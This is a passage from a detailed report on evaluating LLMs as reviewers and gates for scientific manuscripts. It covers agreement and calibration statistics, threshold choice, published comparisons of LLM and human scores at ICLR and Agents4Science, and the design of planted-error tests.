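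Published uses of AC1 may have had a similar problem. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), one clinician diagnosed dependent personality disorder in one of ten patients and a second clinician diagnosed it in none. Their kappa was 0 and their AC1 was 0.89. On a common scale for kappa, which the paper applies to both coefficients, 0.89 counts as "almost perfect", although the clinicians never agreed that a patient had the disorder. Zec and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.78 for classifying trial designs, and suspect that their evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common ones.

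Kappa has a weakness too, because it is hard to compare between batches with different mixes. The original reviewer's kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.30 between the two batches even though its error rates stayed the same. Either coefficient is reasonable for comparing two hydrologists when neither is the reference, but once there is a reference, the false pass and false block rates are more informative. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) sensibly uses AC1 for its lopsided data and also counts the relevant studies each LLM wrongly excluded.

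### Measuring discrimination

A verdict hides how close the decision was. Suppose the reviewer actually gives each manuscript a percent chance of being sound, and the gate passes anything marked 70 or higher:

| Reviewer's score | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 70 | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| 50 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 30 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sound manuscript has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsound one, with a tie counting as half. With 40 sound and 60 unsound manuscripts, there are 2,400 pairs to compare. Each of the 18 sound manuscripts marked 90 scores higher than 58 unsound ones and ties with 2, which gives 59 points. Each sound manuscript marked 70 adds 50 points, each one marked 50 adds 30, and each one marked 30 adds 9. The total is 1,960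 points, so the AUC is 1,960 / 2,400, or 0.82. Random scores would give about 0.5.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sound manuscripts passed against the share of unsound ones passed as the threshold changes. AUC therefore summarises performance across all thresholds, but a gate uses only one.

If the human reference is itself a score, rank correlation does a similar job. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match. With n manuscripts and no ties:

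rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

If people rank five manuscripts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the reviewer ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Adding 20 points to every score the reviewer gave would not change the correlation, because the ranks would stay the same.

AUC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it can mislead someone choosing a reviewer for a gate. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) evaluated AIPR, a commercial manuscript reviewer that he founded and runs, on 100 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them rejected. Running on GPT-5.4, AIPR had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.80 for the same model with a one-paragraph prompt, although that gap could be chance. With a cutoff of 60 out of 100, chosen in advance, AIPR labelled almost every paper an accept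 and would have been nearly useless as a gate. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, while the simple prompt reached 72%. Georgantas treats the cutoff as a diagnostic and does not propose using it.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability curve plots the reviewer's stated chances against the observed rates. For the 100 manuscripts, stated chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% correspond to observed rates of 90%, 47%, 20% and 10%. A perfectly calibrated reviewer's points would lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This reviewer's stated chances are accurate for the manuscripts it rates highest but too high for the rest.

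Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of manuscripts at each point. The gaps are 0, 23, 30 and 20 percentage points for groups of 20, 30, 30 and 20 manuscripts, so the ECE is 0.20. When scores are spread out, an evaluator must first sort them into groups, and the result depends somewhat on the group boundaries.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome across all manuscripts, without grouping them. Sound counts as 1 and unsound as 0, so a sound manuscript marked 90 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while an unsound one marked 90 adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average here is 0.210, and lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves with better discrimination.

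A reviewer can discriminate perfectly between sound and unsound manuscripts and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving every sound manuscript a 90% chance of being sound and every unsound one 80%. If 40% of manuscripts are sound, a reviewer that gives every manuscript 40% is calibrated but can't distinguish the sound ones from the rest.

| Reviewer | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
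| Original | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.210 |
| 90 for sound, 80 for unsound | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.388 |
| 40 for everything | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |

The reviewer that gives every manuscript a score of 40 has perfect calibration, but it cannot distinguish between them. The reviewer with the perfect AUC has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, and at a threshold of 70 it would pass all 60 unsound manuscripts. Raising the threshold to 85 would be enough to remove every error.

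Many LLM reviewers give a quality score rather than a probability, so their scores must be converted to probabilities before anyone can assess calibration. For the version of AIPR that ran on GPT-5.4-mini, ICLR had rejected 77% of papers scoring 64 to 66, but only 35% of those scoring 70 or 71. A difference of about five points on a 100-point scale therefore separated probable rejects from probable accepts in this test, which the scale alone would not reveal. Half of the 300 papers were accepted ones by design, so the same scores would correspond to different rejection rates in the conference's normal mix of submissions.

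### Recalibration

There are several ways to translate a reviewer's scores, and they differ mainly in how much freedom they allow.

The simplest correction is to shift every score by the same amount. The 100 manuscripts have an average score of 60, but only 40% are sound, so the shift subtracts 20 points from each. This corrects the average but doesn't change the shape of the calibration curve. It also makes calibration worse for the top group, because manuscripts scored 90 were already calibrated.

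A logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

chance of being sound = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Changing a moves the curve sideways and changing b makes it steeper or flatter. The best fit to the 100 manuscripts has a = −4.97 and b = 0.0729.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance that the manuscript is sound. It uses the observed share of sound manuscripts at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose shares are in the wrong order. If 25% of manuscripts marked 30 had been sound but only 20% of those marked 50, it would give both scores their combined share, 22%. The real shares are already in order, so it leaves them unchanged.

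| Original score | After a shift | After a logistic curve | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| 70 | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| 50 | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30 | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.159 |

The zero for isotonic regression comes mostly from fitting and testing the correction on the same manuscripts. Only 20 manuscripts scored 90, and 18 of them were sound, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of sound manuscripts at that score runs from about 70% to 97%. With so little data, the logistic curve may well do better on new manuscripts, because it is less flexible and so less likely to fit noise.

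Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function cannot correct a reviewer's ranking, because if manuscript A scored higher than manuscript B before, it still does afterwards. AUC depends only on which manuscript in each pair scores higher, so it stays at 0.82 after the shift, the logistic curve (if b is positive), or any other strictly increasing rescaling. The possible gates also stay the same, because every threshold on the new scale passes the same manuscripts as some threshold on the old one. Isotonic regression can create ties when it pools groups, but it never puts B above A.

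Recalibration won't help a reviewer that cannot tell good work from bad. If a reviewer scores at random, recalibrating it would move every score to about 40%, the base rate, which would be accurate on average but useless for deciding which papers to pass. Improving the ranking takes a better model or more information, such as access to the results files. If the reviewer is harsher on some fields than others, a separate correction for each field can also improve the ranking.

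### From the pass rate to the true share of sound work

A journal might want to know how much of its incoming work is sound without paying experts to read it all. The reviewer's pass rate is a poor estimate. In the example it was 50%, while the true share was 40%. But the reviewer's known error rates make it possible to work backwards. Passed manuscripts are either sound ones that the reviewer correctly passed or unsound ones that it missed:

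pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

And solving for the true share gives:

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, this is (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 18 of the 50 passed manuscripts are unsound.

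The formula divides by Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, so J is 0.10. If 40% of manuscripts are sound, the reviewer would pass 49% on average. But if by chance it passes 52% of a batch, the formula estimates that 70% are sound, and if it passes 46%, the estimate is 10%. When J is zero, the pass rate is the same however many manuscripts are sound, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

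Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate. Its core is this variance:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/U + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/S] / J²

P is the pass rate in the new batch, n is the size of that batch, and T is the corrected share. S and U are the numbers of sound and unsound manuscripts that experts labelled to measure the error rates. Suppose the reviewer passes 500 of 1,000 new manuscripts, and the error rates come from the original 40 sound and 60 unsound ones. The three terms are 0.00025, 0.00126 and 0.00064. Their sum divided by 0.25 is 0.0086, which gives an estimate of 40% plus or minus 18 percentage points. (Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment that makes the interval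 slightly wider, 21% to 59%.)

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 labelled manuscripts. Running the reviewer on a million more unlabelled manuscripts would narrow the interval only to about 17 points either way. The uncorrected pass rate has a narrow interval, 47% to 53%, but the correct value lies outside it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, or PPI. PPI takes the reviewer's pass rate in the new batch and subtracts its average excess in the labelled one. The reviewer passed 50 of the labelled manuscripts and the experts 40, so the excess is 10 points. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the experts' figure and lets the LLM's verdicts adjust it only as far as their accuracy warrants. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples PPI is more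 precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give the following for the example:

| Method | Estimate | Margin (95%) | If the true share rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rate | 50% | ±3 points | 70% |
| The 100 expert verdicts alone | 40% | ±10 points | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 40% | ±18 points | 80% |
| PPI | 40% | ±10 points | 60% |
| PPI++ | 40% | ±8 points | 49% |

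The last column shows why the Rogan–Gladen correction is worth keeping, although it is less precise than PPI. It works even when the share of sound work changes, provided that the reviewer's two error rates do not, whereas PPI assumes that the new batch resembles the labelled one. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

In the second row, if the labelled manuscripts are a random sample of the new batch, using the experts' verdicts alone gives a narrower interval than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a reviewer with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before the correction can beat the experts' verdicts alone, even with unlimited LLM verdicts. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude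 Opus 4.6 was closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Error rates can also change from one source of manuscripts to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's output and reuse them for another's. Suppose the 1,000 manuscripts came from one writing system, and a second system writes more polished papers, on which the reviewer's specificity is 50% instead of 70%. Only 30% of the second system's papers are sound. The reviewer passes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% of them, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate that 58% are sound. The second system therefore appears far better than the first, for which the figure is 40%, although it is worse.

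Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data, when LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting both values and their difference, with intervals, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. This reduces the savings from reusing the error rates.

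### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should depend on how bad each error is. Suppose a manuscript has a calibrated chance c of being sound. Passing it has an expected cost of (1 − c) × the cost of a false pass. Blocking it has an expected cost of c × the cost of a false block. Passing is cheaper when:

c > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false block)

If a false pass and a false block are equally harmful, the threshold for passing is 50%. It rises to 75% if a false pass is three times as harmful, and falls to 25% if a false block is three times as harmful. These thresholds apply to calibrated chances, so a raw score of 70, which meant a 47% chance, meets only the 25% threshold.

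Counting the errors in the example leads to the same choices. Each cost below uses the cheaper error as its unit.

| Pass manuscripts marked | Unsound passed | Sound blocked | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if a false pass is 3× worse | Cost if a false block is 3× worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 90 | 2 | 22 | **24** | **28** | 68 |
| 70 or higher | 18 | 8 | 26 | 62 | **42** |
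| 50 or higher | 42 | 2 | 44 | 128 | 48 |
| All | 60 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 60 |

The gate's original threshold of 70 is the best choice only if blocking a sound manuscript is between about 1.1 and 4 times as bad as passing an unsound one. That might be true at an early gate, where a false pass wastes some computing time and a false block ends a good project. At a final release gate, a false pass is probably the worse error because it puts an unsound paper into circulation. If a false pass were 20 times as bad as a false block, a manuscript would need at least a 95% chance of being sound to pass, and this reviewer should not pass anything on its own.

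Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest J, which in the example is also 70. J gives equal weight to the two error rates. Because the example has 60 unsound manuscripts and only 40 sound ones, each false block counts 1.5 times as much as a false pass. Whoever runs the gate may disagree with that weighting, so it is better to write down explicit weights, even as rough guesses, than to accept the ones the formula implies.

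Any threshold chosen this way will look better on the manuscripts used to choose it than on new ones. At a threshold of 90, the reviewer passed 2 of 60 unsound manuscripts, a false pass rate of 3%. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, a 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 11%, and picking the best of several thresholds favours those that did well by chance. Choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect. If someone tests 20 prompts that are no better than a coin toss on 20 manuscripts each, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will get 15 or more right.

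Collot and colleagues therefore call for separate labelled data to tune the threshold. For a gate, this means using one set of manuscripts to fit the recalibration and choose the prompt and threshold, freezing all three, and then measuring the false pass and false block rates on manuscripts not used for those choices. If someone adjusts the threshold again after seeing the results, the test manuscripts become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.

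## How closely do LLM reviewers' scores and decisions match those of people?

Researchers have compared LLM reviewers with people on several thousand manuscripts, nearly all submitted to machine-learning conferences. The better models separate accepted from rejected papers about as well as one human committee predicts another's decisions. Models differ much more in how high their scores are. Some give almost every paper a good score, some are harsher than people, and the same model can be lenient or harsh depending on how researchers use it.

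### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, against ICLR's real decisions. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017–2024, some of which the model may have seen in training. The other contained papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. For comparison with human reviewers, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and the other committee's disagreements as errors.

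| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | LLM reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | LLM reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| False pass rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False block rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of papers accepted in the reference decisions | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Share of papers passed by the committee or LLM being tested | 26% | 58% | 66% |

On the 2025 papers, the LLM reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, and Yamada and colleagues describe it as on par with human reviewers. But it passed 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. Their balanced accuracy is the same because it averages the success rates on rejected and accepted papers, and the LLM reviewer was right about 83% of accepted papers, compared with 48% for the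 committee.

The two committees were about equally strict. Each accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the second rejected 107 papers that the first had accepted and accepted 96 that the first had rejected. The second committee's false block rate is high because the first accepted only 206 papers, so the 107 are about half of them. The 96 are a much smaller share of the 558 papers that the first rejected. The LLM reviewer's errors were mostly papers that it wrongly passed. It passed two thirds of the 2025 papers, although ICLR had accepted only 44% of them.

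Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the LLM reviewer (0.67) than for the human committee (0.49). F1 combines the share of papers passed by the reviewer that were in fact accepted with the share of accepted papers that the reviewer passed. It gives no credit for correct rejections, and it tends to rise when a larger share of the papers was accepted. A program that passed all of the 2025 papers would have an F1 of 0.61, which is also higher than the human committee's score.

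The two sets of numbers come from different conferences, so the comparison is inexact, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment with duplicate committees. After balancing the numbers of accepted and rejected papers, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the LLM reviewer and the committee, though this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

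A small change to the prompt was enough to reverse the balance of errors. In a smaller test, with one review per paper, Yamada and colleagues told the reviewer what to do when it was uncertain:

| Instruction added to the prompt | False pass rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Accept when uncertain | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from either instruction and kept the original prompt. That is reasonable if judged by balanced accuracy, which counts accepted and rejected papers equally, because the original and cautious prompts both score about 70%. But the choice matters a lot for a gate, because the cautious prompt passed 18% of rejected papers and the original passed 45%. The cautious prompt's errors also look much more like those of the human committee.

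### Finding weak papers and ranking good ones

Georgantas registered his hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before he compared any of AIPR's scores with a decision. He then scored 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, using GPT-5.4-mini and the version of each paper that human reviewers had read. The AUC was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.87. His published rates give the following counts, where orals are the accepted papers that ICLR chose for talks:

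| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected | Accepted as posters | Accepted as orals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 53 | 4 | 2 |
| 64–66 | 52 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 67–69 | 56 | 25 | 22 | 9 |
| 70–71 | 49 | 17 | 23 | 9 |
| 72–81 | 84 | 15 | 41 | 28 |

ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with 50% of the whole sample. Using the larger GPT-5.4 on 100 of the same papers, AIPR put 15 in the lowest group, and ICLR had rejected all of them. Georgantas estimates that at the conference's normal acceptance rate of about 27%, ICLR would reject 96% of the lowest fifth. Flagging papers at random would be right 73% of the time at that rate.

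A high score was less informative. ICLR had rejected 18% of the papers in the top group, and among accepted papers the correlation between AIPR's score and the human ratings was only 0.11. Georgantas read the reviews of weak papers that AIPR had scored highly and found that human reviewers had often rejected them because they judged the contribution inadequate, which competent writing can obscure, or because of a defect that AIPR could not detect without running an experiment or re-deriving a proof.

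Georgantas claims only that a low score can flag a paper for closer human attention, and his results support that for one conference. He has a commercial interest in the outcome, though the registered plan and the released data partly offset this. Outsiders can check his analysis of the scores but can't reproduce the scores because AIPR's prompts are proprietary.

Most of AIPR's discrimination probably comes from the underlying model. The simple prompt, at about 50 words, reached an AUC of 0.80 on GPT-5.4. AIPR, which uses a rubric of about 2,200 words and a second pass with a literature search, led it by 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.16). With 100 papers, the test could reliably detect only a lead of about 0.10 or more, so the longer procedure may still help somewhat.

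Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. All three models distinguished accepted from rejected papers, but none separated orals from posters as the human ratings did. This comparison unfairly favours the human ratings, because the conference uses them when choosing orals. The NeurIPS committees also barely agreed on which papers were outstanding, so the models' failure may be partly due to inconsistency in how people choose orals.

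The AAAI-26 pilot provides no agreement figure, because its AI reviews contained no scores. Its survey suggests a similar weakness, though the respondents were volunteers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that the most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also thought the AI reviews focused on minor issues more than human reviews did. The AI reviews' largest advantage over human ones was in identifying technical errors. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

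### Scores bunched together

One recent model's scores were closer to the average human score than individual reviewers' scores were. *Style over Substance?* (2026) covers 504 papers from ICLR 2026. For each paper, it sets one human review aside, averages the others' scores, and measures how far the held-out human's score and the LLM's score are from that average. Alignment is 1 minus this distance, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the whole scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the held-out humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

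A reviewer can align with human scores more closely than people do by staying near the middle, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's closer alignment doesn't make it a better judge than a human reviewer. If two people give a paper 4 and 8, they are 4 points apart, but a program that gives every paper a 6 is only 2 points from each of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did more than stay near the middle, since its scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71.

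Many LLM reviewers use only a narrow part of the scale, and Alharbi found an extreme case. He tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older open-weight models (anyone can download and run them), on 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects a mean score of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. From the text alone, both models gave every group a mean between 7.0 and 7.2. When Alharbi added the figures, Qwen's means rose to between 7.5 and 8.1.

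Alharbi's test should have been easy, because his main sample left out papers with human means between 4.5 and 5, which widened the gap between the clear rejects and the rest, and most of the accepted papers were in their improved final versions. He also had Qwen act as an editor and decide on each paper after reading the reviews and the manuscript. Its decisions matched ICLR's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with a mean score of at least 6. The mean scores were above 7 for every group, so that rule probably accepted nearly every paper, and the 60.6% may be little more than the share of the sample that ICLR had accepted. The same two models also missed most of the errors he planted.

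Narrow scores can still contain information. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on papers from ICLR 2026:

| Reviewer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gap between accepted and rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Llama | 7.9 | 0.8 | Almost none |
| Qwen | 7.9 | 0.7 | Almost none |

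GPT-5's gap is little more than half the human one, but its scores are also about half as spread out. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps are similar, at 0.87 for GPT-5 and 0.81 for people. (The human spread probably includes disagreement between reviewers of the same paper, which would lower the human figure.) Recalibration could therefore help with GPT-5's scores, but not with those of Llama or Qwen.

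### Variation between runs

An LLM reviewer can give the same manuscript different scores on different runs. Georgantas measured this by scoring ten papers repeatedly with GPT-5.4. The median standard deviation of a paper's scores was 0.7 points with AIPR and 2.8 points with the one-paragraph prompt. He considers this greater stability the main benefit of AIPR's longer procedure.

The difference matters for papers close to a cutoff. If a paper's scores are normally distributed with an average one point above the cutoff, the paper would fail on about 8% of runs if the standard deviation is 0.7 and about 36% if it is 2.8.

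However, a point on AIPR's scale is not equivalent to a point from the simple prompt, because AIPR's scores are tightly bunched. The middle three groups in its results span only 64 to 71. A program that gave every paper a 70 would have no variation between runs, but it would be useless. Relative to the differences between papers, AIPR's advantage may be smaller than the fourfold difference in points suggests. The evidence is also thin, since each of the ten standard deviations comes from only two runs.

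Georgantas argues that bunched scores are an advantage because stable scores near the acceptance bar are easier to act on than scores that are more spread out but noisier. He hasn't tested whether bunched scores help people make better decisions.

Combining several reviews is another way to reduce variation. In the smaller test by Yamada and colleagues, balanced accuracy was 0.72 with one review, 0.66 with three and 0.77 with five. The margins of error are about ±0.1, so these differences could be due to chance.

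### Three models reviewing the same papers

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, was the first conference where AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored its 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). All three models received the same prompt, which the organisers had refined on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 to raise the correlation with human scores.

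The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, close to the 0.50 that Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts for two human reviewers at NeurIPS, although the papers were very different. The models disagreed far more about the level of the scores. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. Tuning the prompt for correlation could not be expected to fix this, because correlation ignores the level of the scores.

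The conference sent the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the width of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

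These gaps may not hold for the other submissions, because selecting papers for high LLM scores favours those that the models overrated. The experts also didn't review the 174 papers that scored below 4, so we can't tell how many of them deserved to pass.

### Evidence from other fields

The largest comparison outside machine learning used hypotheses instead of manuscripts. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, who judged hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a web-searching version of o4-mini then rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

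The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points. Given two hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently for novelty, the o4-mini system picked the same one as the scientist just 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. (The study's finding that AI rarely says no is about generating ideas. Every model proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists did.)

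A short hypothesis gives a reviewer much less information than a full paper, so these results are weak evidence about manuscript gates. They are more relevant to systems that let an LLM choose which ideas to pursue. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

For complete papers, the best evidence from another field comes from a comparison of GPT-5 Pro with paid experts on about 50 social-science papers. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, had selected the papers. GPT-5 Pro agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its ratings were less extreme. It raised nearly all of the experts' shared concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. The researchers ran it once per paper and could not rule out that it had seen some of the papers in training.

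### Why the results differ

GPT-5 scored ICLR 2026 papers about 2.5 points higher than people did. At Agents4Science, it was the harshest of the three LLM reviewers and the closest to the human experts. The model was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the contrast, but the prompts, papers and scales were all different.

In studies that give several models the same papers and prompt, scores and decisions vary widely by model. In Yamada and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o passed 3% of rejected papers and blocked 88% of accepted ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 74% of rejected papers and blocked 3% of accepted ones. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama-3.3-70B scored the 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human mean, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below it.

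Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that is more recent than Llama-3.3-70B, was also among the most generous, so newer models are not always stricter. Li and colleagues also often found larger inflation for papers on machine-learning systems and causal reasoning than for papers on neuroscience or reinforcement learning.

The mix of papers can even change whether a model looks lenient or harsh. Suppose people give rejected papers an average of 4 and accepted papers an average of 7, and an LLM reviewer gives everything a 6:

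| Share of accepted papers in the sample | Human mean | LLM mean | LLM compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.9 | 6 | 1.1 higher |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 higher |
| 75% | 6.25 | 6 | 0.25 lower |

Li and colleagues drew their ICLR 2025 papers equally from orals, spotlights (a tier between orals and posters), posters and rejects, so about three quarters had been accepted. GPT-5.4 might look less harsh, or even lenient, on the conference's normal mix, which has a larger share of rejects.

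The sample can also affect how well scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones, because excellent papers are easier to tell apart from rejects than ordinary accepted papers are. A third of the accepted papers in AIPR's test were orals, which are normally much rarer. This probably made little difference, since the AUC calculated from the five score groups is about 0.81 for all accepted papers and 0.79 for posters alone.

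Agents4Science scored papers from 1 to 6 and AIPR scores them from 0 to 100, so their gaps in points are not comparable. ICLR's forms in 2023 and 2025 allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A reviewer who thought a paper was slightly better than a 6 had to choose between 6 and 8, which can turn a small difference in opinion into a two-point gap.

How well an LLM reviewer separates accepted from rejected papers seems to depend mainly on the model. GPT-5.4 did this well even with a 50-word prompt, while GPT-4o and several open-weight Llama, Qwen and Pixtral models barely separated the two groups. Leniency depends heavily on both the model and the prompt, and the choice of papers can make a reviewer look more or less lenient than it is.

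### How lenient are 2026 models?

The evidence on recent commercial models is mixed, and it comes entirely from machine-learning papers:

| Model | Papers | Scores compared with human scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ICLR 2023 and 2025 | 0.45 and 0.54 points lower | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and 2025 | Lower in all three sets | Li and colleagues |
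| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | ICLR 2026 | Closer than Gemini's on rejected papers and posters; lower on orals | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ICLR 2026 | Higher | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |

The common claim that LLM reviewers are too generous fits Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it does not fit GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 well, at least with the prompts in these studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most generous reviewer at Agents4Science. The alignment figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't show whether those models are too generous, because alignment does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

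When an LLM acts as a gate, its scores for papers that should fail matter more than its average score. Li and colleagues found that LLMs as a group overrate weaker submissions. A model that does this can still be harsh on average if it also underrates strong ones. The ICLR 2026 results are more useful here because they report rejected papers separately. They are also less exposed to contamination, since the decisions on Li and colleagues' papers were already public when GPT-5.4's training data ended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so leniency may have changed again.

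LLM reviewers can be overconfident even when they score papers strictly. Li and colleagues also compared reviewers' confidence in their scores, and most models rated their confidence about 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than people did, including some that scored papers below the human average.

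## Do LLM reviewers catch the errors a gate exists to stop?

An LLM reviewer can score papers much as people do and still miss a wrong number in an abstract. In recent tests, error detection rates have ranged from 12% to 99%, depending on the model, the kind of error, the instructions and the files the reviewer can read.

### How a planted-error test works

Suppose the abstract and the results table of the flood-mapping paper both state that the model found 91% of flooded pixels. A tester changes the abstract to 94%, gives the paper to an LLM reviewer, and checks whether the review points out the contradiction.

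Alharbi planted errors of this kind using find-and-replace edits proposed by Pixtral-Large. Some edits changed a number or strengthened a claim. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or rewrote a figure's description so that it no longer matched the image.

A missed error is informative only if a careful reader could have found it. If a tester changed 91% to 94% everywhere, including the table, nothing in the paper would contradict the new number, and only someone with the results file could catch it. Alharbi therefore left contradicting evidence in the paper and verified that each error was detectable. For nine of the errors, that evidence was only in a figure.

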